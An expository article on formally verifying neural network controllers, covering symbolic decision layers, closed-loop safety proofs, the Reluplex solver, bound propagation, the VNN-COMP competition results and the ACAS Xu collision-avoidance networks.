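# Formal verification of neural network controllers as an alternative to a symbolic decision layer

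## Neural controllers and the case for a separate symbolic layer

A neural controller, or policy, is a neural network that maps the measured state of a system, such as a car, an aircraft or a satellite, to an action. Control engineers call the system the plant and model its motion mathematically. The controller acts on the plant, sensors measure the plant's new state, and the controller acts again. Together, the controller and plant form a closed loop.

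Networks suit this work because training can balance soft goals, such as passenger comfort and energy use, that are awkward to write into a hand-made control law. But training produces a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the car will do in an untested state. Formal verification is one way to remove that doubt. It uses mathematical and logical methods to establish that a system meets an exact requirement in all its behaviours. Designers of autonomous systems have often verified only a small set of explicit rules and used those rules for the important decisions. The alternative is to verify the network itself and drop the rules.

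### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control is the usual small example, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use it throughout *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. One car follows another along a single lane, and the front car holds a constant speed. The state consists of the gap between the cars and their relative speed, which is the rate at which the gap changes. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and picks an acceleration between full braking and full throttle. The plant is a pair of differential equations, one for how the gap changes with relative speed and one for how relative speed changes with the chosen acceleration. The specification, the exact statement of what must always or never happen, is that the gap stays above zero.

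An engineer who tests this controller picks some starting states, runs the loop in a simulator or on a track, and looks for collisions. Each run tests only one starting state. Gap and speed are real numbers, so even a modest range contains infinitely many states, and a network that brakes properly in a million runs may still accelerate in some thin region between the sampled points. A proof covers every state in a specified set, including any that testing missed.

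Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, show such a proof for a deliberately simplified car, whose controller sets the velocity directly and instantly. Their position p can be read as the gap, and v as the rate at which it changes (negative when the car closes in). If the gap starts positive and the controller runs at least every T seconds, it is enough that the controller only picks v such that p + Tv > 0. Until the next decision, the gap after t seconds is p + tv, which is positive because it lies between p and p + Tv inclusive. The same argument applies after each decision, so the proof covers trips of any length without test drives. With a gap of 10 metres and half a second between decisions, the condition permits any closing speed under 20 metres per second.

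A neural network verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which is inconvenient but safe.

The word "verified" also covers two different claims about a neural controller. An input-output property requires that every input in a given set produce an output in a given set. For the car, one such property is that whenever the gap is under 10 metres and the car is closing at 5 metres per second or more, the network commands braking of at least 3 metres per second squared. Closed-loop safety requires that no trajectory from a given set of starting states enter an unsafe state. A network can satisfy the input-output property without being safe in closed loop. For example, a network that always brakes at exactly 3 metres per second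 squared satisfies the property above. But if the car starts 4 metres behind a front car moving at constant speed, and is closing at 5 metres per second, it will collide, because it needs 25/6, or about 4.2, metres to stop closing.

Teuber and colleagues argue that analysis of the network alone cannot justify the safety of the whole system, because it leaves out the physics. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, makes the same point. A proof of closed-loop safety may cover only the next few seconds or may hold without a time limit. Cruise control needs the second kind, because it must stay safe for the whole trip.

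### The symbolic decision layer

In the car above, a single component makes all the decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, defend a design with three layers instead. The bottom layer is hardware. The middle layer handles continuous control, and they place neural networks here, alongside autopilots and other conventional control systems. The top layer is a separate symbolic component that makes high-level decisions using explicit, inspectable rules. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to the destination, and the top layer makes a decision only when a new destination or a fault requires one. The decision layer is checked by formal verification, the control layer by mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware by physical tests.

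Fisher and colleagues keep neural networks out of the top layer because, although a network can act autonomously, the reasons for its actions are hard to recover. They want a decision-maker with explicit reasons that an engineer can inspect. They call it a rational agent and program it in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. Beliefs are statements about the world, stored as logical formulas in a list, that the program currently treats as true but that may be wrong. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the program is pursuing now. Rules connect the three. In one of their examples, if the goal is to eat and the agent believes that it has money and no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

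The verification method is model checking, which checks every possible execution of a system against a logical property. The group's tool, AJPF, checks the agent's actual program, not a simplified model of it. It runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can backtrack and take every branch. If an execution violates the property, AJPF returns that execution as a counterexample.

Dennis, in a later paper also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives about the smallest example that can go wrong. An agent has two rules, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. An obstacle may be present or absent, and so may a path, which gives four cases. The priority of the rules matters only when both are present, and an agent that puts following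 the path first then follows it into the obstacle. Checking the four executions exposes the mistake. Dennis reports that errors of this sort, where several things happen at once and nobody specified which comes first, are typical of what the method finds.

The group has also tried the car-following task. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruise-control agent that aims to drive at the speed limit. The agent accelerates if it believes that this is safe and that the driver is touching neither pedal, and it brakes when it no longer believes it is safe. The group proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They then extended the agent to change lanes by the UK Highway Code, staying left except to overtake, and proved that it changes lane only when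 it believes the move is safe.

The belief "safe" comes from outside the agent. An earlier team had derived an inequality that roughly compares the point where the following car could stop, allowing for reaction time, with the point where the leading car could stop. They had proved with a theorem prover that obeying it prevents collisions. In the tests of the cruise-control agent, a simulated environment evaluated the inequality and passed the agent a yes or a no. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume "safe" is calculated correctly. Their proof shows that adding goals and traffic rules does not make the agent disobey the answer.

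That division of labour makes the proof feasible. The continuous motion of a car has infinitely many states, but the agent receives only yes-or-no alerts about whether a value has crossed a threshold. The simple cruise-control agent uses four beliefs (safe, at the speed limit, driver braking, driver accelerating), so the checker has sixteen combinations to try each time the car acts. The checker doesn't need a model of traffic either, because it tries the combinations in every possible order, including unrealistic ones, and confirms that the agent responds correctly to all of them.

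Even so, the number of states and the checking time grow quickly. Dennis reports that checking one property of a cruise-control agent took 4,906 states and a little over 32 minutes. When she let the checker assume that a driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, it needed 1,677 states and about eight minutes. Real drivers may break these assumptions, so her group adds a monitor that watches for violations after deployment. When they removed the software's power to override an unsafe driver and let the simulated driver accelerate at will, the monitor reported a violation.

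The satellite experiments of Dennis and colleagues show the same growth. Checking a single satellite that had to take its place in a formation, with no faults possible, took 33 states and ten seconds. Checking a property that allowed for failure in any of three thrusters took 16,609 states and an hour and nineteen minutes. The two runs checked different properties, so the comparison is not a clean measure of scaling, but Dennis and colleagues call the technology very slow. Model checking did find cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a thruster that broke again after the agent had recorded it as repaired, and the programmers added rules to handle them.

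These proofs establish less about the satellite or the car than "verified" suggests, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. A conventional safety proof shows that nothing bad ever happens, whereas theirs shows that the agent never believes that something bad happens and never chooses a course that it believes will lead there. They check whether the system makes correct choices given its beliefs, and leave the accuracy of those beliefs to other methods. In one of their examples, a search-and-rescue robot may leave a collapsed building only if it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If a survivor lies under rubble that the sensors cannot penetrate, the robot can wrongly believe that the area is empty and leave, and the proof would still hold.

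The proof also does not cover whether actions succeed. In the satellite theorem, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position if a request for a route always produces one and if following a route always ends with the satellite believing that it has arrived. These two conditions are hypotheses about the control software and the thrusters. Someone has to establish them separately, by analysis of the control system or by testing, and then combine the results. The group claims that its approach has the advantage of stating these hypotheses explicitly in the theorem instead of hiding them in a model of the world.

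They give two reasons for settling for this. First, no model of the real world is exact, so a proof about outcomes would always rest on somewhat false assumptions. Second, people already judge human operators in the same way. A safety case for a manned aircraft assumes that the pilot, given the right information, will try to keep the aircraft safe, and does not examine how the pilot makes decisions. An agent's choices can at least be examined. They translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air into logic, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on shall each turn right, and proved that their aircraft agent follows them, given its beliefs.

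The second reason is stronger for failures that come from a bad decision on good information. In a car whose camera software has to work out whether the lane ahead is clear, much of the danger is that the information itself may be wrong. The architecture moved the learned component out of the decision layer, but that component now computes the belief on which the decision depends.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Luke Muehlhauser asked how transparent rule-based systems remain as they grow, and proposed comparing 100,000 rules with 100,000 nodes in a Bayes net (a graph of probabilistic dependencies, not a neural network). Fisher replied that he would hope a symbolic language could reduce the rules to 1,000, or even 100, against the net's 100,000 nodes. He gave no example of a system where this had happened. His hope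 assumes that a complicated task involves few high-level decisions once the language is abstract enough to leave out low-level detail.

Much depends on that hope because, in the same answer, Fisher conceded that the proof methods scale poorly. He said that individual rules stay fairly readable as their number increases, but that verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible. The intention is therefore to keep the agent as small as possible, so even planning is left to separate low-level modules. The small, verifiable agent chooses among the plans they produce, and those modules may well be unverified.

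Later work has kept this design. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) makes it a general recommendation that symbolic components should make a system's executive decisions so that engineers can verify them, with runtime checks as the fallback where the decision-maker is opaque. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, restrict neural networks to narrower functions such as classifying images, and argue that rules also support explanation. Their example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. If an operator asks why it went to waypoint C and not waypoint B, the system can answer from its stored beliefs that there was an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. A nuclear inspector could also ask why it can't go to a forbidden location, and the agent would test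 the instruction internally and report which rule blocks it. This was a proposal that they had not yet built.

### The argument for verifying the network instead

Dennis presents her design as an alternative to the many projects that use machine learning to link inputs directly to outputs. People who build these systems need another reason to trust them, and the obvious candidate is a proof about the network. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) treats the formal verification of neural policies without a runtime shield as a separate line of research.

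Prebet and colleagues come closest to arguing explicitly for dropping the safeguards. They compare three ways of holding a neural controller to a proved description of safe driving. A monitor checks each action as the car drives and hands over to a fallback controller when an action is unsafe. A shield picks the most probable safe action from the network's ranked list. Verification establishes in advance that the network never picks an unsafe action in any state the description covers. The first advantage they list for verification is that it "allows the deployment of autonomous, unmonitored NN Control Systems". It also works where no sensible fallback exists, and where the actions form a continuous range rather than a short list.

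They propose to do without a monitor, which can only veto, whereas a symbolic decision layer also chooses. The argument that a proof can replace the whole layer therefore requires further steps, and the four premises below are a reconstruction of them. Neither Prebet and colleagues nor Fisher's group states the argument in this form.

1. The safety property is one that engineers can state over the network or over its closed loop. For the car this looks easy: the gap stays above zero. But the rules in a symbolic layer do other work as well, such as keeping left except to overtake. The premise requires an exact formula, in terms of measured states, actions and time, for everything that the rules were there to guarantee.

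2. A sound tool can decide that property for the network actually used. "Decide" means that the tool returns a proof or a concrete counterexample in the time available, and not "unknown". "Actually used" means the network on board, at its full size and with its final weights, and not a smaller relative that happens to be easier to analyse. The prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard trial of such tools.

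3. The proof's assumptions hold in the deployed system. Prebet and colleagues prove their highway car safe on a single straight lane, where neither car reverses or exceeds a fixed top speed, the controller reacts at least every T seconds, and the brakes always deliver at least a stated minimum deceleration. A car with worn brakes is outside the theorem. These conditions play the part that true beliefs and successful actions play in the proofs about rule-based agents.

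4. Nobody needs a record of the controller's reasons beyond the proof. Dennis and colleagues hold the opposite. A certified system may have a duty to report after an accident or a near miss, and they want the report to say what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. A network that maps states to accelerations leaves a log of states and accelerations. The premise is that this log, together with the theorem, is enough for regulators, investigators and users.

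If all four premises hold, the symbolic layer can be removed from the running system, and the network can choose the action directly from the measured state. Rules may well remain in the specification or the proof, as they do in the work of Prebet and colleagues. If one premise fails, returning to an agent that makes every important choice is not the only option, because other designs combine networks and rules.

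## Checking an input-output property of a network

The argument for dropping the symbolic layer depends on a tool that can decide whether the onboard network satisfies a property. Input-output properties are a good place to begin because they concern only what the network computes and leave out the plant.

To check that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y, a verifier searches for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. For the cruise-control property from the previous section, it searches for a gap under 10 metres and a closing speed of at least 5 metres per second at which the network commands braking of less than 3 metres per second squared. If the verifier finds such an input, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable"), and the input is a counterexample that shows the property is false. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds for all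 of X.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state a property as linear conditions on the inputs together with linear conditions on the outputs, and later tools accept much the same form. This form does not directly cover conditions that mix inputs and outputs. For example, the simplified car of the previous section stays safe if its controller always picks a velocity v such that p + Tv > 0, which combines an input (the gap p) with an output (v). An engineer can work around this by adding an output node that computes p + Tv, with T fixed at, say, half a second, and searching for an input that brings it down to zero. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a test problem for an aircraft-taxiing controller whose designers did the same and copied the network's inputs to its output layer.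 Braking distance is harder to fit because it depends on the square of the speed. In another of the competition's test problems, on power grids, the designers had to build squares and sines into the network itself, so the verifier has to handle them there.

### Four cases for two nodes

Each node in a network multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. In many networks it then applies ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. A node is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Without ReLU, the whole network would be one linear formula. Searching for an input that violates the property would then be a linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities. Solvers can find values that satisfy such a list, or show that none exist, in time polynomial in its length.

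Katz and colleagues use a small network with one input, x, and two hidden nodes. One hidden node receives s = x and outputs a = max(0, s). The other receives t = −x and outputs b = max(0, t). The network's output is y = a + b. Only a contributes when x is positive, and only b contributes when x is negative, so y = |x|. Katz and colleagues say the output always equals the input, which is true only when x is at least 0. Their example restricts x to between 0 and 1, so the error doesn't affect it.

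Suppose the property is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Anyone who recognises the absolute value can see that it holds, since y never exceeds 1. A verifier has only the weights to go on. It looks for an x in that range with y at 1.5 or above (if no output reaches 1.5, none exceeds it). Each of the two nodes is either active or inactive, which makes four cases:

- Both nodes are active. Then x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and y = 0.
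- Only the node for a is active. Then x ≥ 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- Only the node for b is active. Then x ≤ 0 and y = −x, which is at most 1.
- Both nodes are inactive. Then x = 0 again, and y = 0.

No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds. The same method works for any ReLU network, because fixing the state of every node makes the network linear, so each case is a linear program. But a network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2^n cases. Each of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks has 300 nodes, and so up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues observed that solvers that enumerate the cases run into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory.

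Many neurons cannot change state within the input set. If x ran only from 0.2 to 1, the neuron for a would always be active and the neuron for b always inactive, and a single linear program would decide the property. The verifier has to consider both states only for unstable neurons, whose sums can take either sign. A wide input set usually produces more of them than a narrow one, so a property is harder to prove over a controller's whole operating range than for small disturbances around one state. One of the competition's benchmarks isolates this effect. Its generator, ReluSplitter, takes a network and a property and produces a second network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to verify.

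### Why the worst case is hard

Nobody has found a method that avoids this growth on every network, and complexity theory gives a reason to expect that nobody will. Katz and colleagues argued that the search for a violating input is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate checkable in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the thousands of known NP-complete problems.

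The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". An example is (A or B or not C). The task is to find values that make every clause true. Katz and colleagues translate any such formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and they build the network from three gadgets:

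- The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.
- The disjunction gadget handles one clause. It adds the clause's three values and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − sum). The result is 0 if all three values are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU stops a clause with two or three true entries from counting more than once.
- The conjunction gadget adds up the results of all the clauses. With n clauses, the total is n only if every clause is true.

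The query is then whether the network's output can equal n. An input that produces n satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Inputs to a real network can take values other than 0 and 1, however, so the construction needs a further gadget. For each input x between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and require a result between 0 and ε. They claimed that only values within ε of 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that every value between 0 and 1 passes. At x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are zero.

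The formula (A or A or A) and (not A or not A or not A) has no solution. But with A = 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so each disjunction gadget gives 1 and the total is 2, the target for two clauses. The network's output would therefore wrongly indicate that the formula has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty gadget with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is the absolute-value network from above shifted by a half, and require it to equal zero. That happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.5 its value is −½, which rules out the false solution.

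Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate, but an input is a list of real numbers, and nobody had shown that a violating input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which nodes are active, which takes one bit per node and can be checked with a linear program. According to Sälzer and Lange, a 2021 journal version of the Reluplex paper repairs the gadget differently but keeps the old argument about the certificate.

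The theorem therefore still holds, now with a corrected proof. The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when their number is bounded. Other restrictions on the network help little, and Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

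These are worst-case results. Unless P equals NP, no tool can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, but a particular trained controller may be far from the worst case. The result also implies that one of the two possible answers is easier to check than the other. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that none exists has no comparably short certificate in general, so it depends much more on the correctness of the tool.

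### Reluplex

Reluplex stands for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex is a standard method for solving linear programs, and Katz and colleagues extended it so that the solver can leave the state of most ReLU nodes undecided while it searches.

Ordinary simplex keeps a current value for every variable. Each variable has a lower and an upper limit, and linear equations connect the variables. The equations determine some variables from the others, which are free to change. The method repairs limit violations with two operations. An update changes a free variable and recalculates the computed ones. A pivot rewrites the equations so that a computed variable and a free one swap roles, and an update can then change the formerly computed variable directly. If a computed variable lies outside its limits and none of the free variables can move it back, the problem has no solution.

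Reluplex represents each ReLU node by two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output. In the small network, these pairs are (s, a) and (t, b). The linear equations relate s and t to x, and a and b to y, but they do not relate s to a. Reluplex handles the rule a = max(0, s) separately and may violate it temporarily during the search, just as simplex may temporarily violate a variable's bounds. The solver first brings variables back within their bounds, then corrects a violated pair by changing either variable.

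Katz and colleagues demonstrate this by asking whether x can lie between 0 and 1 while y lies between 0.5 and 1, a query that has a solution. Each equation has an extra variable that measures its error and must be zero.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output y is below its lower limit, so an update sets it to 0.5.
2. The equation y = a + b is now off by 0.5. A pivot and an update remove the error by raising a to 0.5.
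3. All limits hold, but a is 0.5 while s is 0, and max(0, 0) is not 0.5. An update repairs the pair by raising s to 0.5.
4. The equation s = x is now off. A pivot and an update set x to 0.5.
5. The equation t = −x is now off. A final pivot and update set t to −0.5. The value of b is 0, which is correct for a negative t, and everything holds.

The solver has found x = 0.5 with output 0.5 and has not examined any of the four cases separately.

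The query for the 1.5 property, with x between −1 and 1 and y at least 1.5, has no solution, so repairing one violated constraint keeps breaking another. Suppose the solver reaches y = 1.5 with a = 1 and b = 0.5. For a to be 1, s and x must also be 1, but then t is −1 and b should be 0. Setting b to 0 forces a up to 1.5, which requires an x outside the permitted range. Raising t to 0.5 instead makes x = −0.5, and then a should be 0.

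When the solver has repaired the same pair five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it stops repairing, splits the problem into two cases, s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0, and solves each. With s ≥ 0, x is at least 0, so t is at most 0, b is 0, and y equals s, which is at most 1. With s ≤ 0, a is 0 and y equals t, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the property holds. Two cases were enough because fixing one node also fixed the other.

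That last saving comes from bound tightening. When a variable is a weighted sum of others, the solver can compute its upper bound from the upper bounds of the variables with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. If this shows that a node's incoming sum can't be positive, the solver marks the node inactive and never splits on it. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLU nodes, tightening had fixed the rest as active or inactive. The calculation takes time, so they ran it on the whole set of equations only once every few thousand pivots.

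Tightening can also produce a contradiction, in which a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, and the solver can trace which split caused it. If eight nested splits are active and the fifth caused the contradiction, the solver discards the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of backtracking through them one by one.

Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete. Their program runs it in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors weaken the guarantee.

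They first compared the program with five general-purpose solvers. Four were SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The fifth was Gurobi, an optimiser for linear and mixed integer problems. The test used two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries about whether a given output could reach a given value. Each solver had four hours per query.

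| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |

Gurobi's logs support the idea behind Reluplex, since Gurobi quickly solved every query that needed no case splitting and ran out of time on every query that did. The comparison with the SMT solvers is less direct, because they calculate with exact fractions, which is slower but safer than floating-point arithmetic. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured how fast each program finds an input, not how fast it proves that none exists. Such proofs matter more for a safety property, and Katz and colleagues also obtained them for the aircraft networks, though some took many hours of computing. The advance was still large, since earlier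 dedicated tools had managed only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, suggest training networks that are easier to verify. Their early experiments indicated that many narrow layers are generally easier for the solver than a few wide ones. They also note that some of the more successful verification efforts until then had dealt with activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, and that attempts on networks with smooth functions such as sigmoid had scaled far less well. Replacing one large network with a family of small ones also helps. The designers of the ACAS Xu networks had done that because of hardware limits, before verification was a concern. A smaller network may be less accurate, so a developer may have to give up some performance to get a proof.

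### Bounds in place of exact values

Reluplex searches for one exact assignment of values. Most of its successors begin with bound propagation, a faster calculation of guaranteed lower and upper limits for every node, layer by layer up to the output. If the upper limit on y is below 1.5, the property holds and no search is needed.

The simplest version uses plain intervals. For x between −1 and 1, both s and t lie between −1 and 1. After ReLU, a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. The calculation treats a and b as independent, so it allows both to equal 1 at once, although a is 1 only at x = 1 and b is 1 only at x = −1.

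Linear relaxation keeps the connection. It encloses ReLU between straight lines and carries the lines through the network as formulas in x. Suppose a node's sum z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive. On that range the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so max(0, z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L). With L = −1 and U = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2. For the two nodes of the small network this gives

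a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds the two, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1. This proves the property without splitting, and 1 is also the true maximum.

The lower limit depends on the line chosen to bound each ReLU from below, which can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With slope 1 for a and slope 0 for b, y ≥ x, so y ≥ −1 over the whole range. With the same slope for both nodes, x cancels and y ≥ 0, which is exact. A verifier can adjust the slopes step by step to tighten the limit, much as training adjusts weights.

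Relaxed limits are over-approximations. At x = 0 the two upper lines allow an output of 1, but the network gives 0. This slack does not affect the property in such a small network, but in a deep one it accumulates from layer to layer, and the output limits can become too loose to determine whether the property holds. Bound propagation alone is therefore sound but incomplete.

### Branch and bound

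Branch and bound turns the quick, incomplete calculation into a complete method. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they decide the property. Otherwise it splits the problem into parts, computes bounds for each, discards the parts that these bounds settle, and splits the rest again. The bounds tighten as the parts shrink.

Even plain intervals are enough to verify the small network after one split at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the sum t is never positive, so b is 0 and y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds.

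A verifier can split either the input range or the state of an unstable neuron. In the small network these are the same split, because s equals x. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as a cruise controller that reads only a gap and a relative speed. With thousands of pixels, halving the range of each one would create too many cases to check, so the verifier splits neurons instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, roughly follows this rule, splitting inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger networks. Neuron splitting always terminates on a ReLU network, because once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the remaining problem is linear and a linear program can solve it.

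The plan resembles that of Reluplex, which also splits late and uses tightened limits to cut off branches. Between splits, however, Reluplex performs long sequences of pivots, each dependent on the one before. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many parts of the problem at once.

α,β-CROWN, whose team is now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines these ingredients. Linear bound propagation on graphics processors supplies the limits. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, which the program improves by gradient ascent. The β refers to the way it uses splits. In the part of the small network's problem where s ≥ 0, a equals x and b is at least 0, so y ≥ x. Over the original range, from −1 to 1, that guarantees only y ≥ −1. But x is not negative in this part, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the inequality true,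 and y ≥ x − βx. With β = 1 the limit becomes 0. Here the verifier could simply have cut the input range in half. A condition on a neuron deep inside a network doesn't translate into a simple range for the inputs, and a multiplier like β carries its effect back to them.

For smaller networks, the program can also pass the problem, with its tight bounds, to an exact optimiser such as Gurobi. In 2025 its developers added a method that uses the constraints to discard regions that cannot contain a counterexample. They report that it cut the problem size and running time by more than half on one family of stability properties for controllers.

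Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex from some of the same researchers, still uses simplex and postpones splits. It also accepts other functions made of straight pieces, such as max-pooling (which takes the largest of several values), and can divide the input region and search the parts in parallel. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, keeps the architecture of an SMT solver. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, it records the combination so the search doesn't repeat it, and it uses approximate limits where Reluplex used simplex. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, pushes whole sets of inputs through the network as zonotopes, shapes made by stretching, shearing and flattening a high-dimensional cube. Nnenum and NNV do the same with star sets, which can represent the outputs of a ReLU network exactly if the tool splits often enough.

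### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, which may take at most six hours in total. Networks and properties use the standard file formats ONNX and VNN-LIB, and every tool runs on rented machines of equal cost. Participants settle their tools' parameters before the organisers publish the final test sets.

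A tool earns 10 points for each instance that it correctly proves or falsifies, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, and the organisers scored nine more benchmarks in a separate track. Kaulen and colleagues report the following results for the regular track.

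| Tool | Score | Reported as proved | Falsified | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

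The first three columns of figures use the strict check, which accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property on the organisers' machine. The tolerant check allows an error of one millionth, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Under the tolerant check α,β-CROWN scored 1600, making it the best tool, or tied for best, on all 16 benchmarks. It had also won the award for the highest score in 2021 (VNN-COMP, 2021). Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the leading tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

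The scores also depend on how many benchmarks each tool could attempt. Nnenum entered 11 of the 16 and SobolBox nine. Marabou is not in the ranking, although its team proposed one of the benchmarks. The next results were due on 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 order may already be out of date.

The methods are starting to appear in ordinary engineering software. Since release R2026a, MATLAB users have been able to call α,β-CROWN through a support package, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to verify the aircraft networks with it.

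For a safety argument, the column of proved properties matters most, but the competition can't fully check it because the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree about whether a property holds, the tool reporting that it fails must produce a working counterexample, or the other tool gets the points. "Proved" in the table therefore means that a tool reported a proof and no competitor produced a working counterexample.

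SobolBox samples many inputs, estimates the range of the outputs from them, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range is safe. Its developers say that such a verdict is unsound. Yet it came third in the number of properties reported as proved, ahead of PyRAT. When the organisers applied the tolerant check, 382 of those verdicts changed from correct to wrong because counterexamples from other tools now counted.

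Two benchmarks test the tools for errors more directly. One contains only false properties, with counterexamples hidden where standard searches rarely find them, so any reported proof points to a bug. For the other, the designer generated 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT formulas and translated them into ReLU networks, using gadgets based on those in Katz and colleagues' complexity proof, so the right answer for every network was known beforehand. Kaulen and colleagues have a stricter long-term goal of requiring each tool to supply, with every claim that a property holds, a proof that a separate program can check.

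## The ACAS Xu networks: what was proved and what still went wrong

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the advice in advance. They modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and solved it for the advice that best lowers the risk of collision without raising too many needless alerts. The resulting lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and the developers worried about fitting it onto certified avionics hardware. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones, which run faster and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

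ACAS Xu uses seven inputs. Five are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the system's own aircraft (the ownship), and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth, τ, is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory. The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

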